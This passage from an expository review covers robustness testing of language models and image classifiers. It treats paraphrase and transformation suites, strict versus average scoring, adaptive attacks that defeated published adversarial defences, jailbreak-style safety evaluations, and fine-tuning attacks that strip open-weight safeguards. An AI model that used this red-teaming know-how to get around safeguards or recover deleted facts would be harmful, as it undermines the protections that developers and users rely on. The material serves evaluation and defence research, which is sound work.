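The first step is to state the property in a form that a test could refute, which D'Amour and colleagues call a "contract". For knowledge editing, it might read: "Asked about an edited fact in any ordinary wording, in English, German or Hindi, the model gives the new answer at least 90% of the time." The suite then needs paraphrases and translations into German and Hindi, with a pass threshold of 90%, but it doesn't need to test French or the effects of further training.

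Testers next choose transformation families that the claim covers, and they can use published ones. The 191 relations that Cho and colleagues catalogued come from 44 papers and cover 24 language tasks. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that runs 36 of these relations, chosen partly because they are common and easy to understand. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its 17 tests on the levels of language, from spelling up to dialect. They include typing errors, passive sentences, negation, casual style and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore.

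Then the tester generates the variants. Ordinary code can add spaces or change capital letters. Paraphrases need a language model, which may get them wrong, so they must then pass a validity gate. In the paraphrase experiment described earlier, Faghih and colleagues used three filters. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because it would hardly test anything. A language model then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information. Finally, a separate program checked that each version logically implied the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs, they agreed that the two questions meant the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

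Otmakhova and colleagues relied more on people. GPT-4o wrote the variants, and four crowd workers per item checked that the change was the intended one and that the sentence still made sense. Workers also gave new answers to the changed items, because some changes, such as adding "not", can alter the correct answer.

A suite also needs controls, the most basic of which is to run the same items untransformed. If the gate removes half the paraphrases, the rest may belong to unusually easy questions, and comparing them with the full benchmark would be misleading. Otmakhova and colleagues therefore compare each set of variants only with the originals it came from. A test of a model edit should include asking the unedited model the same questions, since it may already favour the new answer. Repeating an identical question shows how much the answers vary by chance.

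Comparing answers can be hard when a model writes freely. LLMORPH turns two answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and by default treats them as equivalent if their similarity is at least 0.8. In one test, it gave GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked what features glaciers form. The sentence doesn't contain the answer, and GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown". After the tool added random spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque". The mismatch exposed an error without anyone supplying the right answer.

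The method can also raise false alarms. When Cho and colleagues checked failures by hand, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A single failure rate for the whole suite would mix reliable tests with tests whose failures are mostly false alarms.

FLUKE gives another reason to score each family separately. One of its tasks is to spot whether the last line of a dialogue contradicts what came before. Adding a negation lowered scores by about 19 points for GPT-4o and 24 for Claude 3.5, while spelling errors lowered them by a point at most. The models seem to have judged consistency largely by whether the same words were repeated. When the task was to find names in a text, negation had no effect but changing the capital letters lowered scores substantially, so no single family would have revealed the main weakness in both tasks.

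These models are old. Each test also has only about 100 items per task, so a change of one or two points is only one or two answers. The drops under negation are far too large to be explained by the small number of items.

### Three ways to add up the versions

Within a family, each item still has several versions, and the tester has to combine them somehow. Faghih and colleagues define three main scores for this. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model is right on version $j$ of item $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, with $N$ items and $m$ versions of each. Then

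$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}, \qquad A_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j c_{ij}, \qquad A_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j c_{ij}.$$

The first two are the average and the strict score from the table of five edited facts near the start. The "any" score is new here and counts an item as correct if at least one version is right. It is 100% for that table because even fact 5 is right in one paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues call the difference between the "any" score and the strict score the *reliability gap*, which is 80 points here.

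They read the "any" score as an estimate of the knowledge the model contains but doesn't always retrieve. That works for open-ended questions, like those in their experiment, but not for multiple choice. A model that picks at random among four options, once for each of six wordings, will pick the right one at least once on 82% of questions.

The strict score has the opposite weakness, since it counts failing one version of a problem the same as failing every version. GPT-4.1's average over all wordings of the school mathematics problems was about four points below its original score. When each problem was scored by its most common result across the wordings, the drop was only 0.4 points. So most of the drop in the average came from occasional errors on problems that the model usually got right.

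The strict score suits the claim that a model holds a new fact, but unlearning calls for the "any" score, computed on the facts that should have disappeared. If the model still produces a fact in one wording out of six, that fact hasn't been deleted, though the average would count it as mostly gone. The share of facts that stayed hidden under every transformation in the suite is $1 - A_{\text{any}}$. Using $1 - A_{\text{strict}}$ instead would count every fact that stayed hidden at least once, which is a far weaker result.

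### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, the set of easy tasks described earlier, in November 2026. Its 544 questions test 20 basic skills, such as counting objects or following a simple rule, and Kelly and colleagues gave them to 18 models. A model passes one of the 136 families only if all 16 answers, four to each question, are right. If it has a chance $p_j$ of answering question $j$ correctly on a single try, and the tries are independent, it passes the family with probability

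$$(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^4.$$

A model that never misses three of the questions and gets the fourth right 90% of the time passes only 66% of the time.

On this strict measure, the five best models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%, although all five solved every family at least once. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The gap between the share of families a model solved at least once and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 points.

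The strict score is useful here partly because ordinary scores have almost reached the maximum. Two points separated the top five on single tries, and about 12 separated them on the strict measure. But GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon ranked first, second and third on both measures, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. This is consistent with Hardt's argument about rankings, at least for the first three places.

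The drop in the scores is also less dramatic than it looks. Most of Astra's fall, from 97.8% of single tries to 92.4% of families, comes from counting by family. Its errors were equivalent to failing about 12 of the 544 questions every time. If those 12 had all been in different families, Astra would have passed 124 of 136 families, or 91.2%. It actually scored 92.4%, so its errors must be in a small number of families, including some where it had trouble with more than one question.

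Each question family in Humanity's First Exam starts from one question and adds three variations, which may change the wording, the objects or the layout while keeping the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The exam therefore tests more than paraphrase, and a model may fail because it miscounts the objects in one particular picture. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 of the 136 families include images, and that mistakes in reading images account for 73% of wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less with those mistakes than with text and symbols.

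A transformation suite would report the effects of changing wording, objects and layout separately from one another and from plain repetition. The family score combines all of these, so it can show that a model is unreliable but not what triggers its failures. It also can't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the leading models' single-attempt scores.

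### What a suite costs

Testing more versions requires more answers, but the number needn't be large. Kelly and colleagues sampled each question six times, which comes to 3,264 answers per model and about 59,000 for all 18 models. Lunardi and colleagues collected about 318,000 answers per model in their paraphrase experiment, nearly a hundred times as many, because they reworded six entire benchmarks. A claim about one method rarely needs that many, since with 1,000 tests in a family, the standard error of a failure rate is at most 1.6 percentage points.

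LLMORPH calls a language model two or three times for each input. The model answers the original and the transformed version, and a language model also has to write the transformed version when the change is complex, such as a paraphrase. Cho and colleagues ran an average of about 5,200 tests for each combination of model and relation, so a tester with less money could run a fifth as many and still get usable rates. The tests compare answers with each other, so testers also don't have to pay for labelled data.

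Human checking can cost more than the computing. FLUKE has 17 tests, four tasks and about 100 items for each combination, or about 6,800 items in total. With four crowd workers per item, that makes roughly 27,000 sets of judgements. Faghih and colleagues reduced the human checking by filtering automatically and having people check only a sample. The sample has to be large enough to reveal any errors the filter consistently misses.

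The number of tests rises much faster if a claim covers combinations of transformations. Ten families need ten separate tests, but there are 45 ways to pair them and 1,023 ways to apply one or more of them together. Few testers could run them all. A method that works under paraphrase and translation separately may still fail on a translated paraphrase, and testers can't rule this out unless their suite includes the combination.

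Testing changes to the weights takes more work than testing paraphrases. A paraphrased question requires one more answer, while each round of fine-tuning produces a new model that has to answer the questions again. This is how Zhang and colleagues ended up with well over a thousand fine-tuned models.

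## The case for searching for failures

Once someone publishes a transformation suite, developers can train on it, as they can on any other benchmark. A method may then withstand every transformation in the suite but fail under one outside it. Some researchers therefore prefer to have a tester study how the method works and then try anything covered by the claim made about it. Security researchers call this an *adaptive evaluation*, because the tester adapts the test to the method.

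### Training on a published list

ImageNet-C, a well-known test suite for image classifiers, applies 15 distortions, such as blur, noise and fog, at five severities each. Developers found they could raise their scores by adding distorted pictures to the training data. To keep the test fair, they left out the 15 test distortions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected that this wasn't enough, because two different distortions can look alike. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something close to a blur.

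Researchers wrote 30 new distortions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a classifier with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new distortions as on ImageNet-C. Then they tested seven special training methods.

| Training | Errors on ImageNet-C | Errors on the new list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
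| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

All seven did worse on the new list. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, had been almost nine points better than ordinary training, but its lead shrank to one point and it fell behind AutoAugment. Five models that relied mainly on other methods for robustness showed no consistent drop, so the new list wasn't simply harder. Some of the progress was real, because the best combination's error rate was still nine points lower than ordinary training's.

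The evidence for text is mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training against one kind of text change often failed to help against others, while combined training helped more widely. *destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla language models, reports that training against one kind of change also reduced failures under others, but it gives figures only for models that had already received such training, so they can't show how large the benefit was.

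### Image defences that passed standard tests

Adaptive evaluation developed largely in research on image classification. A change too small for a person to see can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and researchers have published many "defences" against this. A typical claim is that the classifier stays accurate as long as no pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Developers usually supported such claims by running standard programs that search for harmful changes.

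Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from one major conference. Seven shared a flaw that kept standard test programs from finding their failures, though the failures remained. Tests adapted to this flaw defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. A defence that trained the classifier on harmful changes did not have the flaw, and its claims held up.

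Developers responded by testing more carefully. Almost no new defences had gone through adapted tests in 2017, but a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 recent defences, and all 13 failed. Almost all the developers had run adapted tests, but many had reused a test designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to cover a range of ideas, so they were not a random sample, but they chose them before knowing the results and reported every one. The developers of 12 of the defences accepted the findings.

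The pattern has continued. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a defence that had done well against a standard set of search programs. When they ran those programs themselves, the defence still classified 62% of pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A test adapted to the defence, using only known techniques, lowered these figures to 11% and 14%.

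A bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' test produced changes up to ten times larger than the defence was claimed to withstand. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected test. The testers now recommend saving every altered picture and checking it with a separate program. This serves as a validity gate and lets other people reproduce each failure.

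### What a failure proves

Athalye and colleagues point out that a tester needs only one failure to refute a claim about every transformation in a set $T$, while the developer has to rule out every failure in $T$. The tester's example must lie within $T$, however. If a developer claims that a watermark survives paraphrase, its loss in translation may matter to users but doesn't refute the claim. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim about a defence must state the range of changes covered, because otherwise no experiment could properly contradict the claim.

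An average can hide such a failure, so tests of image defences look for the most harmful change to each picture separately. If $c_i(t)$ is 1 when the classifier is right about picture $i$ after change $t$, and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$A_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{t \in T} c_i(t).$$

This is the strict score, extended from a few listed versions to every change the claim covers. It can be well below the worst-case score, as in the earlier table of edited facts.

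Nobody can try every change in $T$, so the figure from a search is either equal to $A_T$ or too high. A weak search therefore makes a method look better than it is. The 62% for the image defence was an overestimate of this kind.

For the same reason, a search that finds nothing may prove very little. If a system fails at random with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ trials is

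$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A directed search should do better, but there is usually no way to calculate how much better.

One way to check a search for failures is to run it on a system that is known to have them. Zhang and colleagues applied such a check, devised by other researchers, to the original test of the image defence. They altered the classifier so that every picture was certain to have a harmful change within the allowed range, then ran the original test on it. The test passed the check only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the original claim.

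Testers also need to say how much effort they made. According to *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), protections whose developers reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps lasted only several hundred when others tested them. Its source, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), gives the developers' figures in training examples and the other testers' in steps. A step usually processes several examples, so some of the gap may come from the units. With 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples would take only 625 steps.

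*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is a better example of how to report effort. It reports that its safeguard resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training, and notes that this is not a very large amount in absolute terms. A reader can compare those figures with how much training a determined outsider could do.

### Skill, budget and noise

The result of a search depends on who does it. Tramèr and colleagues reported that no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences, and concluded that adapted testing could not be automated. Rando, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) that human experts still found the most serious failures in language models. Both judgements predate today's AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break image defences on their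 own. If they can, testers will need less skill, but their results will still depend on the model and the computing budget.

Searches for failures in language models are also hard to compare. With an image, the tester knows which label is correct, but testers have to judge for themselves whether an answer is "harmful". Rando and colleagues add that companies update their models without notice, so a second tester may unknowingly be testing a different system.

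*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) measured several sources of noise in safety tests, which try to get a model to answer harmful requests. Common test sets contain only 100 to 500 requests. If a search succeeds on 75 out of 150, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. The success rate of the same search on the same 8-billion-parameter model also varied from 71% to 85%, depending on choices that a careful researcher might make, such as how the software formatted the chat and how precisely it stored the weights.

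Most testers use another language model to grade answers. Beyer and colleagues compared two such graders on about 5.3 million answers and found that a search method's measured success rate could differ by up to 25 percentage points between them. False successes also become more likely as a search makes more attempts. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a search that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking apparent successes by hand, especially when a search makes many attempts.

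Small test sets take few resources and can still reveal a large effect. Salaudeen and Hardt's work on ImageNot has been cited as evidence that a field can progress with imperfect measurements. Noise undermines comparisons more than refutations. A ten-point gap between two defences tested by different groups may mean nothing. But the fall from 62% to 11% that Zhang and colleagues measured is far too large to be noise, even with only 100 pictures.

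### Fixed budgets and held-out families

Testers can make searches comparable by giving each the same budget. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the effort or the success rate and comparing the other. Hossain and colleagues allow 40 trials for each combination of model and test, across 21 models. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which compares the search programs themselves under one protocol so that testers can pick the strongest.

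A fixed budget makes results easier to repeat, but the results apply only to that budget. If the search program is also fixed, the tester can't adapt it to the method, and developers can train against it. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a language model trained against one known search program. It resisted other programs that tried to make it begin its answer with the same words, but remained vulnerable to one that worked differently.

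Mintun and colleagues suggest that developers train and tune on some families of transformations and that testers use others that look quite different, just as researchers hold back test questions. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) did this with eight families of paraphrase, training a model's internal representations to respond to meaning more than to wording. When the researchers left questions and passive sentences out of the training, it often worked at least as well on those two families as on the six included. When they left out simplified and wordy versions, the effect on those was only 60% to 69% as strong as on the rest.

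Held-out families test whether a method still works under changes its developers didn't prepare for. They have to stay secret, because developers can train on them once they are public, but this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking or repeating the test.

### Guarantees within a stated range

For some classifiers, mathematics can replace the search. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe networks whose design limits how fast their scores can change. If a picture changes by a distance $d$, the list of scores for the classes changes by at most $L \cdot d$, where $L$ is a known constant. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its answer can't change until another class catches up. With ordinary straight-line distance, the answer is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

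$$r = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

If $L$ is 1 and the highest score leads by 0.5, then $r$ is about 0.35. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, that covers changing every number by about 1.6 steps on the 255-step scale. It covers all such changes, including ones no tester has thought of, and the classifier only has to process the picture once.

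A picture without such a guarantee, or *certificate*, may still be safe, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. The share of pictures that are both correct and certified is therefore at or below the true score $A_T$, while a search gives a figure at or above it. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) recommend using both figures to narrow down the true value, but say the gap between them is often large.

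A certificate also covers only the kind of change it is defined for. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a certificate for limited changes to pixel values is unlikely to cover rotating the picture. A certificate doesn't show that the answer is right either, since a classifier that gave the same answer to every picture would earn one for all of them. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions.

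Guarantees have other drawbacks. Requiring a known $L$ limits how a network can be designed. Another approach takes a vote over many noisy copies of each picture. It works with almost any classifier, but it needs far more computation and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with certificates as large as those for older image networks.

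It is also unclear what a certificate should cover for claims about language. Two sentences can differ by one word and mean opposite things, or share no words and mean the same thing, so there is no obvious distance within which every change preserves meaning. A developer could in principle guarantee that a model's answer stays the same when a few letters in the prompt change, but that would not establish that the model won't reveal a deleted fact however someone asks for it.

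## Whether a drop under paraphrase comes from the model or the test

A transformation suite records a failure when a model answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. But the test may have caused the failure. A scoring program can miss a correct answer, a paraphrase can accidentally change the question's meaning, and a strict score can turn a small error rate into a large one. Early experiments on wording did little to separate these causes from real weaknesses in the models.

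### Large effects in early experiments

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, the punctuation after a label like "Passage", and whether the answer options had letters or Roman numerals. With ten layouts tried on each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Layout could also reverse a comparison between models. If one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under another.

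In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 200 rewordings of each task's instruction, then removed the faulty ones by hand. They collected about 6.5 million answers from 20 models on 39 tasks. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another. The researchers concluded that a score from a single instruction is very weak evidence of how good a model is, or even of which model is better.

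Some of these swings are hard to explain as failures of understanding. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4% when asked to pick the longer of two words, but 70% when the two words were in quotation marks. Guessing would get about half right, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise most of the correct answers in the first version.

The model rankings provide similar evidence, though it is only suggestive. Mizrahi and colleagues measured how well the rankings under different instructions agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 reasoning tasks. Only the prompts for the reasoning tasks included an example of the expected answer format, which may explain the higher agreement, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

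### Rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this explanation directly. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, and scored the models in two ways. The first used fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, the rule was log-likelihood scoring, in which the model doesn't write an answer and the option it assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. The second let the model write freely, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

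The two scoring methods gave very different results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the fixed rule, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, ranged from 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give, to 90%, depending on the template. One template asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will give most of its probability to the word "I", so the probabilities it assigns to the bare options may mean little. With the judge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

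The rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's tau. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Fixed rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

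With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8. The average would therefore be 0.92 if 40% of the template pairs differed by one such swap and the others matched. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking still changed considerably with the judge. The results for MATH, a set of competition problems, show that good rules can work as well as a judge. The rule-based program for MATH simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether two are equivalent.

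Hua and colleagues also tested two models from 2023. For one of them, Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when a model did the scoring, so the instability didn't shrink only because newer models are better. Sclar and colleagues had mostly used log-likelihood scoring, and they found even larger gaps when they required each reply to begin with the exact answer. Much of the instability that researchers reported in 2023 and 2024 probably came from the scoring.

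Replacing a rule with a judge only helps if the judge is consistent. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) had 25 models judge the same items under two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". It measured how often each model's two verdicts matched, and compared that with how often they matched when the model got the identical instruction twice. On average, rewording lowered agreement by about 6 percentage points for checking facts and by 18 for rating the coherence of a summary from one to five.

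Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the reply matched. When they used GPT-4o mini as the judge instead, accuracies on ARC-Challenge changed by less than a point. Their judge also agreed closely with human raters. Inconsistent judging is therefore unlikely to explain their result, but it could distort a paraphrase test that has no correct answer to compare with, such as a test of how harmful a reply is.

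### Answers that still change

Better scoring doesn't remove the whole effect. Hua and colleagues had three students read one model's answers, under all 12 templates, to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. For the other 27%, it was right under some templates and wrong under others. That second share was 12% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 48% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues nonetheless take the 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter.

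Changes in individual answers between templates largely cancel out in an average. Gemma-2's score on ARC-Challenge hardly changed between templates, yet on 7 of the 50 questions that the students read, it was right under some templates and wrong under others. Such inconsistency matters little for a ranking, but it can refute a claim that a model holds a new fact.

Hua and colleagues' templates change the instruction, the option labels and the reply format, but not the wording of the question. A test of an edited or deleted fact has to reword the question. An edit made with AlphaEdit, for example, depends on how the model processes the subject of the question, and a new instruction around the same question doesn't vary the subject's name. Evidence that models tolerate new instructions is therefore weak evidence that an edit will hold when the question is reworded.

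Lunardi and colleagues did reword the questions, and most scores fell. The drop was smaller for the more recent models tested in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which applied several kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The study used three kinds of paraphrase and took the most harmful one for each model and benchmark. It lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 1.2 points or less for six open models. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, but it ran with minimal reasoning. Changes to individual words, such as typing errors, lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 9 points.

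The small effect of paraphrase may be partly due to how Romanou and colleagues made the paraphrases. They used GPT-4o, and they point out that a language model may make questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Some people who ask about a deleted fact will word their questions differently than GPT-4o does.

### Faulty paraphrases

A paraphrase can also change the correct answer by accident, so that a model that answers the new question correctly is marked wrong. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) looked for such paraphrases in MathCheck, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. GPT-4 Turbo had reworded each problem, and reviewers had checked that the new versions read well but not that they were logically equivalent to the originals.

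Thomas and Thomas gave four models the original and reworded versions of 129 problems. They flagged a reworded version as faulty if all four models solved the original and at least three failed the reworded one, because several models are unlikely to fail a fair rewording of a problem they all solved. The check costs less than $10 and doesn't require anyone to work out the correct answer to the paraphrase.

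It flagged four of the 129 problems, or 3.1%. The table shows how many problems each model solved in both versions, before and after Thomas and Thomas removed those four.

| Model | All 129 problems | Without the 4 flagged problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) |

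GPT-4o fell from second place to last. Thomas and Thomas conclude that the faulty paraphrases had inflated its score, but the evidence is weak. In the original ranking, each model was only one problem ahead of the next. The rule also makes this kind of result more likely, because it flags a problem only if at least three of the four models fail it. Removing a flagged problem can therefore hurt only a model that passed it, and GPT-4o had passed three of the four flagged problems.

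The new ranking is better only if the flagged paraphrases are faulty, and at least one seems fair. The original problem mentions 0.5 hours a day and has the answer 35. The reworded version changes this to the equivalent 30 minutes a day. All four models multiplied by 30 without converting to hours and got 2,100. This looks like a shared weakness, and Thomas and Thomas hid a real failure under paraphrase by removing the problem.

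The check can also make the opposite mistake and miss a faulty paraphrase. Thomas and Thomas found four such cases when they read 40 of the problems themselves. In one of them, "four times as old as" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old. The models still gave the answer in the key, so the check had nothing to detect.

Adding more models would help less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study that used nine leading models from seven families as judges. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes together provided about as much independent information as two votes.

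The check worked better on Thomas and Thomas's own dataset, which contains true theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. GPT-4o reworded each theorem in several ways, drawn from eight families of paraphrase, and models had to answer "true" or "false". One family changed the logical connectives, for instance from "if and only if" to "exactly when". Two people reviewed 15 of these paraphrases and found that seven were wrong, all of which the check flagged.

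In a typical mistake, GPT-4o turned a one-way statement into a two-way one. The original statement was that if a number divides both *m* and *n*, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o rewrote this to say that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" part, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. Models that answered "false" were right, but the answer key counted them as wrong. Without the seven bad items, the failure rate for this family fell from 22% to about 11%.

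The 47% figure is a poor guide to paraphrases in general. It comes from 15 items in the family with by far the highest failure rate, and with so few items the true share in that family could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. Mizrahi and colleagues had a sample of more than 5,000 instructions, of which about 10% were faulty in one benchmark and 16% in another.

Removing those faulty instructions hardly changed the rankings, with Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after averaging at least 0.95. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that nobody needs to check such paraphrases by hand. With about 200 versions of each instruction, a few bad ones have little influence on an average or on the best score. Faulty paraphrases matter far more in a strict score, because a single one makes every model that reads it correctly fail the whole item.

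### How small error rates add up

A strict score, which requires a model to answer every wording of a question correctly, can make the model look more sensitive to wording than it is, even with perfect paraphrases and perfect scoring. If a model gets each of $k$ wordings right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability $p^k$, as in the calculation for Humanity's First Exam.

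Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 86% of Thomas and Thomas's items correctly, and DeepSeek V3 answered 96.4%. A strict score counts a theorem only if the model answers all six wordings correctly. If errors were independent across wordings, the strict scores would be about 40% ($0.86^6$) and 80% ($0.964^6$). A ten-point difference in accuracy would become a 40-point gap, even if neither model had any particular trouble with paraphrases.

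The observed strict scores were 50% for Haiku and 82% for DeepSeek. Random errors alone would produce a gap larger than these 32 points, so the gap need not reflect a difference in how well the models cope with rewording. Thomas and Thomas acknowledge this and attribute most of the spread between models to arithmetic.

The strict scores still contain some information, because they are higher than chance predicts. Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's right and wrong answers at random across all items 10,000 times, recalculating the strict score each time. The real scores were about nine points higher on average than the shuffled ones, and for six of the eight models in this test the difference was too large to be chance. A model that fails one wording of a theorem is therefore more likely to fail another wording of the same theorem.

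Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found much stronger clustering of errors. They gave nine open models 100 items from each of six datasets, each item in 24 versions that varied the wording, the worked examples, the amount of randomness and other details. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, accuracy was between 95% and 97%. The models answered between 81% and 94% of the reviews consistently across all 24 versions, compared with the 33% to 54% expected if errors were random.

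Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92% of the variation in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that consistency will improve by itself as models master a task, and that researchers could spend less effort measuring it. But two models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy but were consistent on 78% and 56% of questions, respectively. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also counts as consistent here, so high consistency wouldn't show that an edit had worked.

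### Errors on theorems a model knows

A weak model fails many paraphrases simply because it doesn't know the theorem. To exclude these cases, Thomas and Thomas define a *conditional inconsistency rate*. It covers only theorems that the model gets right in canonical form:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\text{theorems right in canonical form but wrong in at least one paraphrase}}{\text{theorems right in canonical form}}.$$

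The failure rates exclude paraphrases that the cross-model check flagged. To compare models fairly, the paper also calculates how often each model failed at least one paraphrase of the 43 theorems that every model got right in canonical form. DeepSeek V3 did so for 2 of the 43 (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 18 (41.9%). Both models would have scored 100% on these theorems in a benchmark that used only the canonical form.

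This comparison controls for which theorems each model knows, but errors still add up over the paraphrases. The lowest accuracy of any model on these items was 87%. If a model had an independent 87% chance of getting each of six paraphrases right, it would fail at least one for about 57% of the theorems. The rate therefore depends on the number of paraphrases, as a strict score does. It could also be too low if some of the flagged paraphrases that were left out were fair questions that most models failed.

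Chance variation in the answers doesn't explain the gap between the two models. Thomas and Thomas sampled each answer eight times, with some randomness, and counted a failure only if the model was right no more than twice. Haiku's failure rate was 35% and DeepSeek's was 4%. Six other models were between 8% and 18%, too close together to rank with only 50 theorems. The gap also appeared in an extended set of 103 theorems, with rates of 42% and 10%, though that set includes the original 50.

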